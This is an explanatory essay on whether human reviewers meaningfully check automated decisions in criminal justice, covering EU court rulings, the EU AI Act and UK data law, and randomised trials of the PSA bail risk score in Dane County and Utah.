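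Enforcement is also weaker in court. In both the EU and Britain, data protection regulators cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a defendant who objects to a judge's use of software has to raise the objection on appeal.

### When a score counts as the decision

Both articles apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated, and companies can try to avoid them by having one company calculate a score and another act on it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (not the human rights court in Strasbourg), considered this in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision.

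The Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have no effective protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

The *SCHUFA* judgment concerned the GDPR, but Article 11 of the directive uses similar words, so the same reasoning could well apply to police and courts. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court relied on the judge's statement that he would have passed the same sentence without the risk score. A court following *SCHUFA* would have more reason to ask what usually happens to people with high scores. Under that approach, the Malaysian sentencing tool would probably not count as making the decision, since magistrates followed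 its recommendation in only a third of the cases studied.

### What an explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice held that the company must explain, in a concise and understandable form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

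The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which gives weak grounds for a challenge if the data are correct, as Freiesleben and colleagues argued.

The ruling is more useful on trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right to know. National law cannot impose a general rule against access. Eric Loomis never got a case-by-case decision of this kind about the COMPAS formula. A European suspect might not get one under this ruling either, because the Law Enforcement Directive's right of access does not mention the logic of automated decisions.

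### Airline passengers and the defence's access to criteria

*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) is closer to criminal procedure. EU law requires airlines to send passengers' booking details to the authorities, who compare them with police databases and with criteria meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals. A person must check each match before the authorities act on it. A Belgian human rights group argued that the scheme violated privacy rights. The Court of Justice upheld the scheme, but only under a strict interpretation.

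Official figures for 2018 and 2019 showed why the human check mattered. On review, at least five out of six people the automated comparison had identified were wrong matches.

The Court of Justice therefore required clear rules for the reviewers, so that they check matches consistently and keep records. The criteria must take account of circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the program's result, the authorities must in principle prefer the reviewer's conclusion. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention. It feared that nobody could understand why such a system had produced a match, which would make the review pointless and could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy.

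While the authorities are still handling the case, they need not show the passenger the criteria, but he must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court. If he goes to court, he and the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The only exception is for threats to state security. Yüksel Yalçınkaya sought similar access to the ByLock data, and the Turkish courts refused without giving reasons.

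This is the strongest of the three rulings for a defendant. It applies directly only to passenger data, but the Court of Justice based this part of its reasoning on the general right to an effective remedy, so lawyers can argue that the same principles apply to other automated matches.

### What the AI Act demands

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. They include helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case, and helping the police or prosecutors evaluate the reliability of evidence or assess a person's risk of reoffending. According to a recital, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. No article of the Act gives defendants a separate right to a human decision.

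Even if the EU AI Act had applied, many of the programs used to convict people would not have met its definition of AI. The Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its outputs, and a recital excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Horizon would not have qualified because it added up transactions. The English online conviction scheme probably would not qualify either, because it applies a fixed fine to a guilty plea.

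A listed program can also be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a preparatory task or detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment. A supplier might use the first ground for a tool that summarises case files for judges, and the second for one like the Jiangsu software that warns of unusual sentences. The supplier itself decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasoning. Software that profiles people never qualifies, so a risk score like COMPAS would remain high-risk.

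Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide to the Act, notes that the final text lists five specific abilities, which the 2021 proposal had left thinner. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
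2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The supplier must build these safeguards into the product or identify measures for the organisation that uses it to take. Article 26 requires that organisation to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A police force that buys a well-designed program but gives it to untrained staff could therefore be in breach even if the supplier is not.

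The EU AI Act has a stricter rule for facial recognition and similar systems. Two people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains. The Act lets EU or national law waive the second check for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate, which removes the protection in some cases where a mistake could lead to an arrest. However, when police use facial recognition on recorded footage, Article 26 forbids them to make a decision with an adverse legal effect based on the match alone.

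Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask for an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The person asks the organisation that used the system, not the supplier. The right does not depend on the decision being solely automated, so it would still apply if a judge signed the decision. But other EU or national laws can restrict it, and it does not include a right to have the decision reversed.

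### The postponed dates

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were behind schedule. For the uses in Annex III, Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that law enforcement is among the postponed uses.

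The Act will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This extra time covers every copy of an existing model, so a court could install a program in 2029 without the new safeguards if the supplier had first sold that model in 2027.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. It is outside the postponed sections, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is postponed, so a court could decide that nobody can use the right before December 2027. The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive continue to apply throughout, and the amending regulation expressly leaves them unaffected.

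### The British test of meaningful human involvement

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision, a term EU law leaves open, as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the Act as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

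The rules on automated decisions by the police and other criminal justice bodies are in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. Previously, these bodies could not take a significant decision by machine alone unless a law required or authorised it. That restriction now covers only decisions that use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or biometric identification, and explicit consent can also lift it. A criminal record does not count as sensitive data, so the restriction would not apply to a program that relied on previous convictions alone.

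Other automated decisions are lawful if the organisation provides four safeguards. It must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The organisation that made the decision provides the human intervention itself.

The organisation can leave out all four safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation or prosecution. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Leaving out the safeguards is reasonable if telling a suspect about the decision would let him destroy evidence. But the suspect may not know about the reconsideration, in which case the reviewer will not hear his explanation.

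Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying whether certain arrangements count as meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to require a proper check or to approve a superficial one.

### What the British regulator expects

The most detailed guidance on the test is a draft from March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Under the draft, a reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, understand the system and its limits, and consider the data the result depends on. The review has to come before the decision takes effect. Checking occasional samples is not enough, because nobody looks at the other cases.

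*Meaningful human involvement*, an ICO report on recruitment software, gives the example of a manager whose screen marks job applicants red, amber or green. He is trained to review everyone, but he reads the green applications carefully and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as solely automated. The same procedure can therefore produce both human and automated decisions, depending on how the reviewer treats each person.

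The draft applies to companies and ordinary public bodies. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) refers the police to separate guidance, although the statutory test uses the same words for both. The draft will also inform a code of practice that British courts will have to take into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described that code as forthcoming on 13 November.

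### A checklist for human review

Together, these rules suggest five conditions for meaningful human involvement. No single law states all of them.

| Condition | Question to ask | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the reviewer change the result? | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26; British draft guidance |
| Competence | Does she know how the program works and where it fails? | The same |
| Information | Can she see the data behind the result? | British draft guidance; *Ligue des droits humains* |
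| Time | Can she complete the check before the result takes effect? | British draft guidance, partly by implication |
| Independence | Can she disagree without being penalised? | Earlier advice from the British regulator |

The conditions on time and independence have the weakest legal basis. None of the laws sets a minimum review time, so a challenger has to show that the reviewer could not have met the other conditions in the time available. On independence, Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) reports the regulator's view that reviewers should be confident they will not be penalised for overriding the system. Such a reviewer can still work for the organisation whose decision she is checking, whereas the European Convention on Human Rights requires an independent and impartial tribunal for a criminal verdict.

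### Two minutes per case

Suppose a public agency uses AI to search for benefit fraud and impose criminal penalties. An employee reviews each case before the penalty goes out. She is properly trained and can reject any result, but her screen shows only a name, a score and a one-line reason, and she cannot open the bank records the AI used. At two minutes per case, she reviews 240 cases in an eight-hour day. If the results were as unreliable as the airline passenger matches, at least 200 of the 240 would be wrong.

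Marta has authority and competence but lacks information and, almost certainly, time. Giving her an hour per case would not help much if she still couldn't see the records. Her independence depends on the office. If her manager questions every rejection but never an acceptance, she has a reason to accept.

In an EU country, the best argument would be that Marta's review is a formality, so the penalties are solely automated. They would then breach the national law implementing Article 11, unless another law authorised them and provided safeguards. The agency would answer that she can reject any case. *SCHUFA* would help the person challenging the penalty if records showed that she almost never did, but the outcome would be uncertain because neither the directive nor that ruling sets a standard for how thorough a review must be.

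The AI Act's oversight duties would not help until December 2027, or possibly August 2030 if the program is already in use. After that, the person could argue that the agency had failed to support its overseer as Article 26 requires. Article 14 does not expressly give an overseer access to raw data, so this argument could fail too.

In Britain, a poor review makes a decision solely automated, which is now generally legal if the four safeguards are provided. An agency that believed Marta's review was meaningful would probably not have provided them, and that failure would break the law unless an exemption applied. If the program used health data and no law authorised the decision, the penalty would also be unlawful without explicit consent. The agency could comply by removing Marta from the process, telling people about the automated decision and reviewing the cases of those who object. This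 might be better for people who object, but it would not help those who pay because they do not understand the letter.

The breach would be clearest if Marta were checking airline passenger matches. *Ligue des droits humains* requires an individual review that can identify wrong matches, and she has no way to identify them.

### A human without a result

Critics object that these laws require human involvement but seldom require any particular result. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, criticises the EU for relying on human oversight to reduce risks without evidence that it works. The AI Act does require high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but it sets no maximum share of innocent people whom a program may flag. An agency could satisfy every item on the checklist and still punish many innocent people if its reviewers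 usually agreed with the program.

One reply is that fair procedure matters apart from the result. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, draws on research showing that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they have had a chance to speak and the authority has treated them with respect. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good performance alone does not give a system the right to decide, and that people need a credible second look. Both arguments support giving the accused a hearing, but they give much less support to Marta's review, which the accused never sees and cannot influence. Acceptance is also a poor measure of justice in criminal cases, because an innocent person who accepts a conviction has still been wronged.

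A better reply is that no law can guarantee correct decisions in advance, so the law has to create conditions in which someone can find the mistakes. Ordinary criminal procedure does this through the rights to a lawyer, to disclosure and to an appeal. The reply holds only if reviewers working under those conditions do find mistakes, which experiments would have to test. It is also compatible with a duty to measure results. An agency could have a separate team with full access to the records recheck a random sample of cases, including those the first reviewer accepted, and publish the share that were wrong. Counting how often reviewers agree with the program is not enough, because frequent agreement could mean either that the program is accurate or that nobody is checking. None of these laws expressly entitles a defendant to a measured error rate.

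## Tests of whether human reviewers correct the machine

Laws that require a human reviewer assume that the reviewer will catch the program's mistakes. The best evidence on this comes from American bail decisions, in which a judge decides soon after an arrest whether a person must pay to be released before trial. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, when a risk score was available, the judge went against its recommendation in about a quarter of cases, but made about as many mistakes as without it.

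Reviewers may accept a program's mistakes (automation bias) or reject its accurate advice (algorithm aversion). *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes a tension between these two biases. A judge who overrides 30% of a program's recommendations may therefore be correcting errors or introducing new ones.

### A randomised trial of a risk score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and criminal record, but not race or sex. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A county formula turns these results into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court. The PSA's developers publish how it works, unlike the developer of COMPAS.

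From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every eligible case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the arrested person's job and family.

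Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the first 12 months. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 people (75%) when not given the PSA and to 705 of 948 (74%) when given it.

The totals hardly differ, but when judges saw the recommendations, their decisions moved towards them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues could measure this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) because staff had calculated the recommendation in every case, even when the judge never saw it.

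| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge required cash | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| PSA recommended cash, judge gave a signature bond | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| All disagreements | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

Seeing the PSA made the judge more lenient in some cases and stricter in others, so the totals barely changed. The judge still refused to require cash in almost half of the cases in which the PSA recommended it.

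The score may matter most in close cases. PBS Wisconsin described a hearing at which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash from a man with three pending cases and a missed court date. The court official said it was a close call and ordered a signature bond, explaining that he was going along with the PSA.

### Mistakes that nobody can observe

If a judge requires cash bail and the person stays in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court or committed a crime if released without it. Some people pay and go home, but the money at stake may change how they behave. Because of this gap in the data, known as the selective labels problem, researchers can see which releases went badly but not which cash bail decisions were unnecessary.

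Random assignment solves part of the problem. In the 2020 data, 494 of the 943 people whose judge had no PSA (52.4%) received a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 503 of the 948 whose judge had one (53.1%). Let *s* be the share of all arrested people who would avoid a new arrest if released on a signature bond. The share who received cash bail needlessly is then *s* − 52.4% without the PSA and *s* − 53.1% with it. Nobody knows *s*, but it is about the same in both groups because cases were assigned by even or odd case number, so it cancels out when we subtract. The PSA reduced needless cash bail by about 0.7 percentage points.

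The other kind of mistake can be observed directly. The share of people who received a signature bond and were then arrested again fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together the two changes reduced errors by 1.7 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who developed this comparison and used slightly updated data, also found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

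Imai and colleagues estimated that 67% of defendants could be released without missing a court date, 20% would miss one whatever the judge decided, and 13% would miss one only if released without bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) had little overall effect on the judge's decisions in any of these groups. There were tentative signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards higher-risk men, while racial differences did not change.

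This method works only if the data include everything that influenced both the judge and the person's later behaviour. The data did not include what defence lawyers said about jobs and families, although the researchers checked how much such gaps might matter. The subtraction method doesn't depend on the data being complete in this way.

### Whether the score alone would have done better

No case in the trial left the decision to the PSA alone. To estimate what would have happened if one had, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the PSA's recommendations with the judge's decisions. Where the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge required cash, they could not know what the defendants would have done if released. They therefore calculated the PSA's error rate under both the most and the least favourable assumptions about those defendants.

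Even on the most favourable assumptions, the PSA alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. Whether the judge or the PSA alone is preferable also depends on how bad each mistake is. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if one needless cash bail was treated as at least 1.63 times as bad as one release that ended in a missed date. At lower values the comparison was inconclusive, and the PSA alone was not clearly better at any value tested.

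They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and told it to decide as if it were a Dane County judge. It would also have imposed more needless cash bail. This result is weak evidence about current models, and Llama 3 did not have the police affidavit or the lawyers' arguments.

Keeping a human in charge protected some people from a harsh program. But the judge did about as well without the PSA, so the trial gives no reason to think that adding it improved the judge's decisions.

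*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the 2020 analysis also covers only one judge. Other judges may override less wisely. In another American bail setting, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. The successful judges seemed to make better use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and they overreacted less to striking events.

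*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results for Dane County. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, signature bonds fell from 58% of cases to 45% when the PSA was available. But across all people, neither the share with a new arrest or charge (28% in the PSA group, 27% in the other) nor days in jail changed significantly.

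Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The PSA may have been poor at telling high-risk people from low-risk ones in Dane County, and bail may have deterred hardly anyone. They estimated that the bail decision could change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, even a perfect reviewer could have prevented little crime, though they could still have spared people needless bail.

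### Judges who decide from the papers

A related trial in four Utah counties is closer to the English single justice procedure, because the judges made the first bail decision without a hearing. Nobody spoke for the defendant. The judges read the charges, an officer's account of one or two paragraphs, and any criminal record they chose to look up. In a random half of cases, they also had the PSA.

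*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from this trial. The Utah judges were harsher than the PSA, whereas the Dane County judge had been more lenient. When the Utah judges could not see the PSA, it recommended release but they required cash in 52.7% of all cases. When they could see it, the figure was 46.1%. Among only the cases where the PSA recommended release, they required cash in about 80% without seeing it and 72% after seeing it.

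The PSA therefore helped some people, but most of those it recommended for release still had to find money for bail. The judges might have been harsher partly because there was no hearing at which a lawyer could mention a defendant's job or family. But the two places also differ in their laws, judges and defendants, so comparing them cannot show whether the lack of a hearing made a difference.

Whether the PSA improved the Utah decisions depends partly on how harmful one thinks cash bail is. The greater the harm, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA. Imai and colleagues add that a risk score estimates what a person will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would change that, which a judge also needs to know. Two people with the same high score may need different decisions if bail would deter only one of them.

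### Older evidence from Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky has calculated risk scores before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In June 2011 it also began recommending that judges not require money bail from lower-risk defendants, those scoring below a cut-off. Albright used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Judges already had the predictions, so a shift in bail decisions only for defendants below the cut-off probably came from the recommendation.

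The recommendations increased bail without money by 50%. Albright argues that they protected judges, because a release that goes wrong does less harm to a judge who followed official advice. However, judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

Judges still often overrode the recommendations. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if Kentucky's judges had always followed them. It actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. This is compatible with Albright's larger figure, which is a relative increase in one type of bail, whereas the release rate also includes people who had to pay.

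*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines the use of risk scores at sentencing in Virginia. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. They were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, apparently because they thought youth reduced blame. An override therefore need not mean that the judge misjudged the risk.

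The scores produced no detectable improvement in public safety and no overall fall in imprisonment, although the state had told judges that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021)). An earlier version by Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. A short trial could therefore be misleading about how people will treat a program after several years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends experimental designs for measuring such changes.

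### What a minute of review can catch

None of these court studies varied how long a judge had for each case, but time could affect how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors with ten minutes per case but only 10% with one minute. At these invented rates, the reviewer would miss 20 errors with ten minutes per case and 45 with one minute.

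| | One minute on every case | Ten minutes on every case | Ten minutes on 100 contested cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of review | 17 | 167 | 17 |
| Errors caught | 5 | 30 | 18 |
| Errors left | 45 | 20 | 32 |

Reviewing every case at the slower speed takes 150 more hours and catches 25 more errors, or one for every six extra hours. An agency might find that too long, but a person facing a wrongful conviction would probably think the time justified. English magistrates sometimes work at the faster speed.

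The last column assumes that the people affected contest 100 of the decisions, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Spending the same 17 hours on contested cases then catches more than three times as many errors as spending a minute on every case. But it does not help the 20 people with wrong decisions who never object, and many people in the English procedure never reply.

Reviewers can also reverse correct decisions. If they do this in 2% of the 950 correct cases, they add 19 errors. The one-minute review then leaves 64 wrong decisions, more than the 50 the program made by itself, while the ten-minute review still reduces the total to 39.

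An agency could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by mixing cases with known errors into their work and counting how many they find. It would have to remove those cases before anyone received a penalty.

### Reviewing a language model

A language model can write a convincing argument for its answer, whereas a risk score is only a number. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. It cites a review of about 60 studies in which people tended to adopt AI advice without checking it adequately. A judge given a well-written draft may therefore find it harder than a judge given only a score to notice that an alibi was left out.

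*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which people judged the answers of an AI system they knew to be right most of the time. The methods tested gave no overall advantage. In one experiment, seeing arguments for both possible answers helped people when the AI was wrong. In the other, people became more confident in the AI's answers after searching online, even when those answers were wrong. A ten-minute review may therefore achieve little if the reviewer spends it looking for reasons to agree with the system.

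Making people think before they accept advice has better support. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier meals, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked some participants to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and made others wait for it. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding an explanation did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an office that chose its software based on staff ratings might end up with a less effective design.

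Time pressure can also change which kind of AI help is best, as Swaroop and colleagues found in a 2024 experiment with logic puzzles. Unlike criminal cases, those puzzles have known answers and don't put anyone's liberty at stake. There seems to be no comparable experiment on judges checking a language model's draft verdict under a deadline.

Feedback may also help. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), telling people the correct answer after each case can help them judge both the AI's accuracy and their own. Courts rarely give judges this feedback. A bail judge hears about released defendants who commit crimes, but not about jailed defendants who would have caused no trouble if released. This one-sided feedback could teach a judge to be too harsh.

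*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of hiring software, proposes an experiment that courts could adapt. It would compare people working alone, people who see the AI's prediction, and people who also see reasons linked to the evidence. Researchers would record how long reviewers took, what errors they corrected and how serious the remaining errors were. They would also check whether reviewers defer to the program more for some groups than for others.

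### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requiring a human reviewer can do harm. Because people cannot reliably correct a program, the requirement makes it look safe enough to adopt without removing the risk of error, bias or inflexibility. The agency can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong instead of answering for its decision to use a flawed tool. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before adoption.

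The Dane County results are a partial answer to Green, because the judge imposed less needless cash bail than the PSA would have alone, so removing the judge would have hurt defendants. But Green also asks whether the agency should have adopted the program, and the results support him there, since the judge did about as well without the score.

Another reply is that a human decision-maker gives the public someone to hold responsible. This is a good argument if the judge has to explain the decision and an appeal court can examine it. Albright's findings weaken it, because judges seem to feel less exposed to blame when they follow a recommendation. They may therefore be less accountable than they were before the program was introduced.

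A more practical objection is that waiting for proof also does harm. Utah's judges required cash from many people whom the PSA recommended for release, and did so less often when they were shown the PSA. If the state had kept it out of court until researchers had settled every question about it, more people would have had to pay or stay in jail. A randomised trial is a reasonable compromise because some defendants get the possible benefit while researchers find out whether it is real.

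The compromise works only if officials wait for the results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that Dane County would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The summary of the final results, which showed no improvement in outcomes, is dated January 2024.
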